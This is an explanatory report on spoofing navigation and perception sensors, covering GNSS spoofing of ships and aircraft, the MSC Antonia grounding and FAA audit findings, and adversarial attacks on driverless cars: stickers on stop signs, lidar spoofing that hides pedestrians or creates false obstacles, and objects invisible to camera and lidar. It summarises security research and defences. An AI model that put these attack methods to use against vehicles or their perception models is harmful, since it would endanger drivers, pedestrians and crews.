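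Radar satellites send out radio pulses and record the echoes, so they can work at night and through cloud. An echo depends on an object's shape and material rather than its colour, so a flat painted silhouette looks much less like the real object in a radar image than in a photograph. The investigative group Bellingcat used a tool based on radar data from the Copernicus satellite Sentinel-1 to find damage across Iran and the Gulf while commercial pictures were scarce. Such data can show that something changed at a site, but they are too coarse to replace the missing pictures. Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, notes that without high-resolution pictures investigators struggle to tell what a destroyed building was and which weapon hit it.

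An analyst can also rely on the supplier's custody of the image. Stephen Wood, who runs Vantor's News Bureau, told SpaceNews that an intact chain of custody shows that nobody outside the organisation could have altered an image. Cryptographic provenance standards could extend that record to later recipients, who often have only a copy of a copy. Wood has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is sound with respect to tampering by outsiders.

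Suppliers sometimes alter satellite images themselves. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) once bought a picture of Volkel, an air base in the Netherlands, from a Dutch company that had doctored it. Mapping services have also blurred military sites in several countries. Blurring is obvious, but FAS worries that governments could instead press companies to replace a missile silo with something that looks harmless. Its researchers have usually found an uncensored picture on another platform, especially one based in a different country.

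## False satellite-navigation signals to ships and aircraft

Ships and aircraft find their position using signals from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and Europe's Galileo, which all work in much the same way. An attacker can imitate these signals from a distance without touching the vehicle or its software. A ship's receiver calculates a new position about once a second, and the crew or autopilot may steer by it at once, whereas investigators can spend days checking a suspect satellite image.

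### Position from signal timing

Each satellite broadcasts its orbit and the exact time. The signal travels at the speed of light, so its delay gives the distance to the satellite. The receiver's own clock is not accurate enough to measure this delay, so the receiver has to work out its clock error along with its position. For satellite *i*, the measured distance is

*ρ*ᵢ = |*x* − *s*ᵢ| + *cb*,

where *x* is the receiver's position, *s*ᵢ the satellite's position, *c* the speed of light and *b* the clock error. Position has three coordinates, so with the clock error there are four unknowns, and the receiver needs at least four satellites. A timing error of one microsecond changes a measured distance by about 300 metres.

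The same calculation produces both position and time. If all the signals arrive late by the same amount, the clock will be wrong but the position will be right. If the delays differ, the position will usually be wrong too.

The satellites are about 20,000 km away, and their signals reach the ground at roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts, so a much closer transmitter can easily overpower them. The format of the civilian signals is public, and GPS adds no proof of origin to them. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) explain in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* that a receiver under attack therefore calculates its position from the stronger counterfeit signal.

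A crew will probably notice when jamming makes a receiver lose its position, but a spoofed receiver keeps displaying a position that may look normal. The US Army seems to consider jamming less dangerous than spoofing. The UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* reports that some tests at White Sands, a military range, involve spoofing, and that the Army placed powerful jammers along the perimeter to stop the false signals from misleading civilian aircraft.

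But jamming may have contributed to an accident there. A medical evacuation plane crashed in New Mexico in May 2026, and Todd Humphreys, who has taken part in GPS tests at the range, thinks it probably encountered this protective jamming. The laboratory says the accident report is the first in which the National Transportation Safety Board has found GPS jamming to be a factor. The report is preliminary, so that finding could still change.

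### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

On 10 May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia was sailing from Marsa Bashayer in Sudan to Jeddah in Saudi Arabia when it left its course and ran aground near the Eliza Shoals. Nobody was hurt, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. The ship was stuck for more than five weeks, which Raymaker and colleagues estimate cost millions of dollars. It lost 46 containers, and another 305 were damaged, according to JCtrans' *MSC Container Ship Crosses Bab el-Mandeb for First Time in 18 Months* (2025).

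The evidence of spoofing comes from the ship's Automatic Identification System (AIS), a transponder that international rules require on larger ships. It broadcasts the ship's identity, speed and position, and normally takes its position from the satellite receiver. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that the AIS data from before the accident contain large jumps and even place the ship about 80 km inland.

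Within days, companies that analyse shipping data attributed the accident to interference. Windward said that spoofing had "likely" caused it, according to *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025). Two days later, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reported a firmer conclusion from an executive at Pole Star Global. The executive called the interference jamming but described spoofing, in which fake signals gave the crew a false position.

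The AIS data are good evidence that the ship broadcast false positions, but weaker evidence of why it ran aground, because they don't record what the crew saw or did. Shipwreck Log's *MSC Antonia* says that the cause was under investigation and that the owners had not commented. Raymaker and colleagues cite Shipwreck Log when they describe the grounding as "attributed to GPS spoofing", a phrase that makes the attribution sound more settled than it was.

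The largest jumps alone are unlikely to explain the grounding, since no crew would steer by a position 80 km inland. A smaller error may have misled the crew, or they may have stopped relying on the display and then misjudged their position using other methods. Spoofing is the most likely cause based on the published evidence, but how it led to the grounding can only be inferred.

Raymaker and colleagues found similar false tracks in the same waters from almost four months earlier. On 21 January 2025, the bulk carrier Charmous appeared to jump onto a straight line running from Port Sudan. At least 11 other ships within 50 km appeared to make the same jump at overlapping times. The latitude of these false tracks matched that of the MSC Antonia's track to the fifth decimal place, or about one metre. This match suggests that the same source was operating on both occasions, and makes a fault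 on the MSC Antonia an implausible explanation for the false positions. It doesn't show who ran the transmitter or how the crew responded.

### Spoofing hot spots at sea

The Red Sea tracks came from a study in which Raymaker and colleagues at Georgia Tech analysed AIS data from more than 367,000 ships between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They reasoned that a transmitter that overpowers GPS across an area should shift the reported positions of many ships at once, so they looked for impossible movements that several ships shared.

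They first examined each ship separately. Software predicted its next position by assuming that it would keep the same speed and course:

predicted position = last position + velocity × elapsed time.

The software marked a report as anomalous if it placed the ship on land or more than 5 km from its predicted position, or if it implied a speed above 60 knots (111 km/h). An episode began only when at least 70% of the reports in half an hour were anomalous. For each episode, the researchers drew a line from the ship's last normal position to its next normal one. They treated places where lines from different ships crossed close together as candidate spoofing zones.

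This produced 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, or about 0.7% of the total. Half of the episodes lasted 40 minutes or less. The researchers found 31 persistent zones and graded the evidence for each.

| Evidence of spoofing | Zones | Locations |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive pattern and outside corroboration | 13 | Black Sea, East Asian seas, Red Sea, Gaza coast, Strait of Hormuz |
| Distinctive pattern only | 9 | North Sea and Baltic, Gulf of Mexico, Panama Canal, Canary Islands, Caspian Sea |
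| Less distinctive pattern | 9 | Rivers in China and Russia, Atlantic and Adriatic |

The zones in the first two rows are the 22 hot spots in *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), from the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for backups to GPS. Ships in the Black Sea seemed to sail in near-perfect circles, while dozens off Gaza appeared to jump to an airport in Jordan. The Gaza jumps coincided with escalations in the fighting, and the researchers suspect that air defences were aiming false signals at drones or missiles and affected the ships unintentionally.

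The method seems to raise few false alarms. It flagged less than 1% of ships in 22 of the world's busiest ports, none of which had reported spoofing. But the middle group in the table is less certain than the first. It includes a Baltic zone with an irregular pattern and a single short burst of activity, while the two Atlantic and Adriatic zones with the same combination are in the weakest group. Consistent grading would probably reduce the count of 22 zones to 21.

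In the Gulf of Mexico zone, almost 200 ships appeared to jump thousands of kilometres at once on 31 December 2024, either north–south or east–west. The researchers found the same event in public data from a US government agency, so a fault in one company's feed is unlikely to be the cause. But each jump changed only the latitude or only the longitude, which might also happen if one of the two numbers was corrupted. Estimates of the number of ships affected range from 13 to 1,196, depending on how strict the criteria are.

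Raymaker and colleagues argue that monitoring such zones could provide early warning. They found spoofing in data recorded in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the 2026 Iran war, when interference became widespread there. That is encouraging, but they analysed the data after that war and the MSC Antonia accident had drawn attention to these places. A fair test would also count the zones where nothing serious followed.

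The total is probably an underestimate, because the method misses displacements under 5 km and interference that affects only one ship. Small displacements may be the most dangerous, because an error of a few hundred metres can look normal on a chart and still put a ship on a reef. Large commercial ships need one or two nautical miles (four to eight minutes at 15 knots) to stop or turn significantly.

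Some ships falsify their own positions. The tanker Hyperion, which several governments sanctioned for carrying Russian oil, appeared to be inland near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route showed no such error. Raymaker and colleagues identify between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships that probably did something similar. In these cases the attacker owns the transponder, and the ship's own receiver may be working correctly. The intended victims are distant regulators and companies that track cargo, since anyone in port can see where the ship is.

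### How a false position spreads through an aircraft

Aircraft also broadcast their positions, and they use satellite navigation for much more than the moving map. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (Franklin, 2026) lists flight management, terrain awareness and surveillance among the functions that depend on it. The GPS Spoofing Working Group, an industry body quoted by Scott, found that spoofing had "severe and cascading effects" because the receiver passes its false position to other aircraft systems. The false data often include the date, time and altitude.

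If an aircraft's clock takes its time from a satellite-navigation receiver, a false time can disrupt equipment that timestamps messages or checks when they were sent. A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a map of high ground. With a false position, it may issue a climb warning over the sea or give no warning as the aircraft approaches a hill. The aircraft's position broadcast can also pass the error to air traffic controllers and other aircraft.

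The instruments may agree with each other and all be wrong, because they share one source. To confirm the aircraft's position, a pilot has to check the map against something independent, such as a radio beacon on the ground, a controller's radar or a view of the runway, rather than against the terrain display.

### How often aircraft encounter interference

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, or about 1,700 a month, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in one month.

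These figures count different things, but underreporting probably explains much of the gap. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in a year, a quarter of them during approach, and RNTF's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) quotes a belief that the true number is 50 times the reported one. The RNTF post dates the 6,000 incidents to 2025, but Scott's article, which the post summarises, dates them to 2024, so 2024 is more likely.

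Interference appears to be increasing, though its total amount is less clear. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, received 67% more reports of jamming and 193% more reports of spoofing in 2025 than in 2023, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*. Pilots may have become more willing to report interference, but IATA also collects flight data. In the presentation *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, Careen, IATA's head of operations, reports that losses of GPS signal in these data have risen by 60% since 2023. This supports the rise in jamming but is weaker evidence of a rise in spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may never register a loss of signal.

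Most of these events do not end in an accident. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026) says some have led to reroutings or diversions. Careen counts eight fatal accidents from all causes in 38.7 million flights in 2025, and notes that aircraft can navigate by other means when GPS fails. The danger is greater when interference coincides with bad weather, low altitude or another fault.

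### What the US Government Accountability Office found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) defences in *Aviation Cybersecurity*, published on 21 September 2026. The FAA had identified spoofing and jamming as threats but had not finished assessing the risks and possible countermeasures. It also had no defined way to detect all radio threats in real time, so it could investigate incidents only after someone reported them. FAA officials cited budget constraints, according to *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, a summary GAO posted in November.

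The audit covered aircraft communications as well as navigation. Pilots and controllers exchange some instructions as text, and GAO found weaknesses in the authentication and encryption of these messages. For example, an attacker could send a false message cancelling a flight's clearance. This would be a fabricated record rather than a false measurement, and a correct GPS position would not reveal it. The Department of Transportation agreed with all nine of GAO's recommendations.

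GAO's November summary describes interference near Dallas in 2022 as a spoofing attack that delayed more than 230 departures, and interference at Denver's airport the same year as a jamming attack. The evidence for an attack is thin in both cases. RNTF's *GPS Jamming hurts aviation safety, DOT must do better* (2023), which discusses an earlier GAO report, says that the Dallas interference lasted 44 hours and that investigators never found its source. In Denver, investigators took 33 hours to find and turn off the source, but the Department of Homeland Security did not say in its report what it was. Interference can also be accidental. GAO itself cites a truck driver who unintentionally disrupted GPS at Newark Airport in 2012.

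### Autopilots, drones and models that use ship data

The published accounts of the MSC Antonia do not identify an AI model as a cause, but GPS spoofing can mislead any automatic system that steers by satellite position, with or without AI. If a ship is exactly on its route but its spoofed receiver places it 500 metres to the left, an autopilot following the route will steer right until the displayed position is on the line. The ship will then be 500 metres to the right of its route.

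Raymaker and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers spoofed GPS on drones and in autonomous vehicles. They also describe mariners' skill and vigilance as the last line of defence at sea. An autonomous ship would have to rely instead on other sensors, or on people ashore who have more information than the position it transmits.

False signals can also mislead software that monitors shipping. The maritime AI company Windward reported that the average position jump in ships' data grew from 600 km in late 2024 to 6,300 km in early 2025. A program can easily discard jumps that large, but a plausible false track, such as one broadcast by a sanctioned tanker, is harder to filter out. It could mislead a model that predicts arrivals or looks for smuggling, even if the model is working correctly.

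### Signed messages and multiple antennas

Galileo offers a defence called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which became operational in July 2025. The satellite sends its message with a code that only the holder of a secret key could have calculated. It publishes the key a little later, and the receiver uses it to check the code. A forger can then use the key too, but only for messages that are already out of date. To recognise these, the receiver needs a roughly correct clock that the false signals cannot reset.

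OSNMA authenticates the contents of the message, such as the satellite's orbit, but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate distance. A genuine signal that someone delays and rebroadcasts could therefore pass the check and still produce a false position. OSNMA also can't restore a position during jamming or help a receiver that uses only GPS. The UT Radionavigation Laboratory notes that certified aircraft equipment relies heavily on a single GPS frequency, so many airliners are unlikely to benefit soon.

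Several antennas provide a different kind of check, because they can show where a signal comes from. Genuine signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, while one spoofing transmitter sends all of its false signals from the same direction. If two antennas are a distance *d* apart, a signal arriving at an angle *θ* to the line between them travels

*d* cos *θ*

further to reach one than the other. This difference should vary between satellites, and if it is the same for all of them, the signals probably share one source. The test becomes less reliable if false signals come from several places or if nearby metal reflects them. It also needs space, extra hardware and, on an aircraft, certification. Raymaker and colleagues list direction checks among the published defences, but describe that research as work in controlled settings.

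### How long an inertial system can stand in

An inertial navigation system measures acceleration and rotation, and uses them to calculate how far the vehicle has moved from a known starting point. It receives no outside signal, so radio interference cannot reach it directly. Its errors accumulate, however. If the measured acceleration is wrong by a constant amount *a*, the speed error after time *t* is *at*, and the position error is

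½*at*².

A cheap accelerometer might have an error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity. A position calculated from its readings would be off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. Such a sensor could help a small drone through a brief interruption in satellite navigation, but not through a long flight.

Airliners carry far better instruments and correct for the Earth's gravity and rotation, so over several hours their error grows roughly in proportion to time. A common rule of thumb is one nautical mile (1.85 km) an hour. The time available is the acceptable error divided by the drift rate. The margins below are illustrative and assume a perfect starting position.

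| Acceptable error | Time at 1 nautical mile an hour | Time at 2 nautical miles an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nautical miles, over an ocean | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| 1 nautical mile, near an airport | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 0.3 nautical miles, on final approach | 18 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 200 metres, for a ship in a channel | 6.5 minutes | 3.2 minutes |

An inertial system can guide an airliner across an ocean but not safely to a runway. Few merchant ships carry inertial systems that good, and ships near land have little room for error.

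The time is counted from the last reliable position, which the crew may not be able to identify. Many aircraft also continuously use GPS to correct inertial drift. If the receiver accepts a false signal, these corrections can pull the inertial position towards the false one, so the backup repeats the error. The inertial system is an independent check only if part of it runs without GPS corrections. Driverless cars face a similar problem when they combine satellite positions with other sensors.

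### Cockpit warnings and crew procedures

A cockpit warning, such as the European Space Agency's JASPER, could help pilots recognise interference before they have relied on a false position for long. It can't supply the correct position, and its value depends on how often it is wrong. The FAA's guide to interference, as summarised in RNTF's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*, lists mistrust of flight deck systems and slow responses to alerts among the possible effects on pilots. A crew that has heard several false terrain warnings may hesitate at a real one, and a spoofing alarm that sounded too often would make this worse.

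Procedures cost less than new equipment and can take effect sooner. On 3 July, EASA (2026) updated its safety bulletin to add advice on electronic flight bags, the tablets that hold charts and other documents, and standard phrases for pilots and controllers to use during interference. In February, EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) set out short- and medium-term measures after 13 EU countries asked for immediate action.

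Procedures still need an independent source of position to fall back on. During the Dallas interference, pilots used ground-based navigation and radar guidance. Careen urges governments to keep ground-based radio beacons and landing systems for aircraft until there are robust alternatives, since authorities may be tempted to close equipment that seems redundant when GPS is working. Ships have fewer such aids. RNTF reports that the British government wants the International Maritime Organization to approve eLoran, a ground-based radio system with much stronger signals than GPS, as an additional source for ships' electronic navigation.

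## Driverless cars: false lidar returns and altered road signs

False satellite signals could mislead a driverless car about where it is, but the car uses its own sensors to find pedestrians, road signs and other vehicles. Many designs combine cameras, radar and lidar, partly because they measure different things and fail in different conditions.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records colour and brightness, so it can read a sign or recognise a traffic light. It does not measure distance directly, and it works poorly in the dark.

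Lidar sends out pulses of infrared laser light and times their reflections. If a reflection arrives after a time *t*, the object is at a distance

*d* = *ct* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, and the 2 is there because the light travels out and back. A timing error of 100 nanoseconds moves the object by 15 metres. By repeating the measurement in many directions, the lidar builds a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of points on the surfaces around the car.

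Radar does much the same with radio waves, and also measures how fast an object is approaching. It works in fog and rain but shows shapes in much less detail.

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of review), describe two ways to combine these measurements. In early fusion, the software merges the sensors' data before looking for objects. In late fusion, it looks for objects in each sensor's data separately and then matches the results. For example, it may draw one box around a car in the camera image and another where the lidar places a car, and treat them as the same object if

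(area in both boxes) / (area in either box) > *τ*,

where *τ* is a threshold that the designers choose. The planning software then decides whether to brake or steer, and generally takes the resulting list of objects as correct.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Road signs were an obvious early target because anyone can walk up to one. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers looked like graffiti, which drivers see often and ignore. A neural network misclassified the sign as the attackers intended in every photograph taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames recorded from a moving car. In their main example, the network classified the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

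The attacker needed access to the sign and complete knowledge of the network, which the researchers had built themselves. The network also had an easier task than a car's software, because it only had to name the sign in a picture already cropped to it, while a car's software first has to find the sign in a whole street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickers did not work on software that does this, but Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to one such detector.

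Researchers had disagreed about whether altered road signs could fool a real car, but neither side had tested a commercial product. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's system in real driving conditions, although the attackers didn't know how its model worked. This showed that such an attack was possible, but a test of one system is little evidence of how many others are vulnerable.

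### Tests on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. They reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign, including that of Eykholt and colleagues, choosing the ones that seemed most likely to work on an unfamiliar system. They developed each attack on two research models, then tried it on the cars without access to the cars' software.

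Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limit signs (one did both), which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The attack worked in only two of them, or 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks moved from one model to another. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

Both successful attacks were on the stop sign function of the same car, and both worked in all three runs. That car's software was therefore more vulnerable to these two attacks than the research models had been, although it read altered speed limit signs correctly. The low average means that an attacker without access to a particular car would have had trouble predicting whether an attack would work, not that production cars are generally robust.

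### Signs that a car remembers

Part of the explanation may be that many cars store signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four models kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

Researchers had usually measured success by the share of video frames in which the model missed the sign. If a car remembers signs, one correct reading during the approach is enough to defeat the attack. Suppose the car has *n* separate chances to read the sign, and the attack succeeds with probability *p* each time, independently. The sign stays hidden with probability

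*p*ⁿ.

A false sign has the opposite advantage, because the car has to accept it only once, so the attacker's chances grow with each try, as they do with repeated prompt injection. With *p* at 50% and five chances, an attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time but gets a false one accepted 97% of the time. (Successive views of a sign resemble each other, so the real gap is probably smaller.)

Wang and colleagues applied a similar correction to attacks on six research models. The average success rate for hiding signs fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, much closer to their result on the production cars. One method could both hide signs and plant false ones, with corrected success rates of 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for planting. The team did not try false signs on the production cars, so the 6.67% covers only sign hiding, which memory makes harder.

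Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one model without it resisted every attack and the model that was fooled had it. Stored maps probably didn't help either, because the researchers put up the signs temporarily on the roof of a car park. The manufacturers' models may have differed too much from the research models, but nobody outside the companies can check this.

The tests had other limits. The cars drove at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with under four seconds at 30 mph, so the software had unusually long to get one correct reading. Each combination was tested in only three runs, and an attack that fails in all three could still have a true success rate of more than 50%. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the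 US in 2023, but that estimate counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

These were also driver-assistance systems, and a driver could still see the stop sign under the stickers.

### The first false obstacles

Stickers barely affect lidar, which measures shape rather than colour. An attacker can mislead a lidar from outside by sending it laser pulses that it registers as reflections. Since the lidar calculates distance from arrival time, a false pulse can create a point where there is no object.

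Adding a few false points to a lidar scan is much easier than making a car detect a false obstacle. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Zhou and colleagues first tried existing spoofing methods against Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. None of the false patterns made Apollo detect an obstacle, probably because they covered too narrow an angle to look like a vehicle close ahead. The researchers then used their full knowledge of Apollo's neural network to choose points that it would misread, and about 75% of attempts produced a false obstacle roughly five metres in front of the car.

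In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacle made a moving car brake hard and kept a car waiting at a red light from setting off after it turned green. The researchers tested the laser attack indoors on one lidar model, the Velodyne VLP-16, and did not attack a real moving car.

### Which lidars resisted

Most later studies used the same VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, compared nine lidars and found that this choice had made the attack look more general than it was. The VLP-16 was the only one on which they could choose the shape the false points formed. With better equipment, they could place more than 6,000 false points on it, compared with about 200 in earlier work on false objects, and could draw the outline of a car or a person. A real vehicle close ahead produces about 2,000 points, so an attacker no longer needed to exploit a weakness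 in the neural network.

Newer lidars resisted such attacks because of features that manufacturers had added to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other. Many of them vary the time between pulses at random, so an attacker can't predict when the next pulse will leave and can't place a false point at a chosen distance. On one newer lidar the interval varied by 0.3 microseconds, which by the formula above scatters false points over up to 45 metres. When Sato and colleagues modelled this effect, false objects fooled most detectors no more than 34% of the time, compared with at least 88% without the random timing.

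Some newer lidars use pulse fingerprinting, sending pulses in a pattern and accepting only reflections that match it. The patterns are still fairly simple. More complex ones would need more laser light, which could harm people's eyes.

Random timing did little against a cruder attack that doesn't depend on predicting the timing. This attack floods part of the lidar's view with false returns so that a real object disappears among them. The table combines these results with later ones from some of the same researchers.

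| Lidar | Creating a false object | Hiding a real object |
|---|---|---|
| VLP-16, first generation | Worked, with a chosen shape | Worked |
| VLP-32c, first generation | Precise shapes failed, but a false wall worked | Worked |
| Newer, with random timing | Mostly failed | Worked |
| Newer, with pulse fingerprinting | Full control of the shape failed | Mostly failed at first; a later method worked at longer distances |

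A newer lidar protects well against false objects but much less reliably against hidden ones, which are arguably more dangerous.

### A car at 60 km/h

Before 2025, physical tests of lidar spoofing had not gone beyond 5 km/h or 15 metres. A lidar on a moving car is also a small target, so it was reasonable to doubt that spoofing would work on a road. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that automatically followed the lidar from as far as 110 metres away, described in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. On a private road, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian standing two metres outside the lane for safety.

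The table gives the results at 60 km/h for two newer lidars, one with random timing and one with pulse fingerprinting. "Hidden" is the attack's reported success rate. "Normally found" is how often the software detected the pedestrian with no attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Random timing: hidden | Random timing: normally found | Fingerprinting: hidden | Fingerprinting: normally found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
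| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |

A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, plus the distance it covers before the brakes engage. With the first lidar, the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until it was too late to stop. The success rate did not fall as the car went faster.

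The figures for the second lidar are harder to interpret. At 20 to 30 metres the attack succeeded 50% of the time, but the software detected the pedestrian only 49% of the time without any attack. If success means only that the software missed the pedestrian, the attack made no measurable difference at that distance. It clearly made a difference at 40 to 50 metres, where it cut the detection rate from 70% to zero.

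These rates are also for individual scans, and a car makes many. If a lidar scans ten times a second, a car at 60 km/h makes about six scans while it covers ten metres. If the scans were independent, an attack with a 50% chance of hiding a pedestrian from each scan would hide them from all six less than 2% of the time, and one with a 96% chance would do so 78% of the time. As with road signs, an attack has to be very reliable to keep something hidden from software that processes repeated scans or images.

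The tests at 60 km/h measured only what the software detected. To test how a driverless car would respond, the researchers used a small self-driving vehicle with a first-generation lidar and Autoware, another open-source driving program. At 5 km/h the vehicle drove into an inflatable car that it had stopped for in the normal test, and at 15 km/h it stopped for a wall that wasn't there. The 60 km/h tests used a different vehicle and lidar.

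Sato and colleagues assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height, and they described their equipment as costly, but they saw no major technical obstacle to an attack on public roads. They acknowledged that robotaxi companies may have countermeasures that the experiments could not test.

### Work from 2026

*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) still describes laser spoofing as hard to sustain against moving vehicles, because the attacker must aim the laser precisely and keep it on the sensor. The roadside tests show that researchers can do this, at least for a few seconds on a road they control.

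Hiding an object this way is also conspicuous because it leaves a patch of scattered points where a lidar would normally record solid surfaces. Sato and colleagues think software could recognise this fairly easily, and recommend that the car then slow down. Recovering the hidden scene is much harder. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the attacked data are close to random noise, and individual false points look no different from genuine ones. The paper's method is meant to reconstruct the scene from a fuller record of the returning light than ordinary point clouds keep.

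Other researchers have studied attacks on positioning. Some driverless cars locate themselves by matching lidar scans to a stored map, so false returns can shift their estimate of where they are, much as false satellite signals can. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of at least 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, with all three matching methods it tested on real ground vehicles. Its successor, *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), includes a defence that compares the lidar's estimate with data from the car's motion sensors, which the attacker's laser can't affect. Attackers may also be able to use mirrors instead of a laser, and *MirrorGuard* (2026) proposes a defence against this.

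There is still little evidence from real roads. Most of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed used recorded data or simulations, and only some included physical tests of the attacks. Attacks on lidar and radar were usually designed for an attacker who knew the system in detail, while many attacks on cameras were not.

### When a second sensor helps

Researchers who find a weakness in one sensor often suggest adding another. This works well when an attacker has to mislead each sensor separately. If one attack makes the camera miss a pedestrian 10% of the time, and a separate attack does the same to the lidar, both sensors will miss the pedestrian at the same time only 1% of the time, provided the failures are independent.

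The benefit of a second sensor also depends on what the car does when the two disagree. If the car brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker has to mislead both to hide a pedestrian, but only one to make the car brake for nothing. If it brakes only when both sensors agree, false obstacles become harder to create and real ones easier to hide. No rule for combining two sensors fully protects against both attacks.

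Many systems don't give their sensors equal weight. *SoK* (2025), another review of attacks on driverless cars, traces how a hidden object could lead to a collision and finds that the collision depends on the lidar dominating the combined result. In such a car, the lidar data might override a camera's correct detection of a pedestrian. Extra lidars may add less protection than they seem to. Lidars interfere with each other when they scan the same area, so probably only one covers each area.

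Driverless cars combine sensors on the assumption that at least one will be right. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether a single object could fool both sensors. An object's shape affects both how it looks to a camera and how it reflects laser pulses, so the two sensors are not fully independent. With complete knowledge of the target software, the researchers designed ordinary-looking roadside objects that both sensors would fail to detect.

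The objects went undetected in more than 90% of cases when the researchers inserted them into recorded street scenes. In a miniature physical set-up with a real camera and lidar, one object evaded both sensors at 85% to 90% of 20 positions. In simulation, a car running Apollo hit the object in all 100 runs and never hit a normal object of the same type. Nobody tested the collision rate with a real self-driving car.

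The attack did not have to mislead radar, so a separate radar-based emergency brake might have prevented some of the collisions. However, Cao and colleagues cite a study in which the emergency brakes of popular cars failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time. Khan and colleagues describe later work in which objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar at once. Only 16 of the 48 studies in their review proposed a defence designed for several sensors, and studies that recommended combining sensors often had not tested whether doing so would stop the attack in question.

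Combining sensors still makes most attacks harder. The stickers on the stop sign would not have hidden a pedestrian from lidar, and the roadside laser was not designed to fool a camera. But sensors that work differently can fail together, so a carmaker has to show that its sensors fail independently.

### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could stop a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The method required no laser, printed pattern or knowledge of neural networks. The group, Safe Street Rebel, was protesting against the expansion of Waymo's and Cruise's services. One member told Disconnect, in *Stopping robotaxis with traffic cones*, that they got the idea from seeing a cone on one of the cars during a bicycle ride.

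Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) attributes dozens of traffic-cone incidents over a few months to one activist group. A Mission Local reporter watched activists stop one Waymo and one Cruise car in the middle of a street within 45 minutes. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reports that the activists asked to remain anonymous because it was unclear whether the protest was legal.

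The activists needed only to reach a car to do to commercial robotaxis on public streets what the laser experiments had done to a test vehicle on a private road. The effect was narrower, because a cone could stop a car but not make it hit anything. Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the protests had little impact on its fleet, but the company had an interest in saying so, and the activists had an interest in making the cars look helpless.

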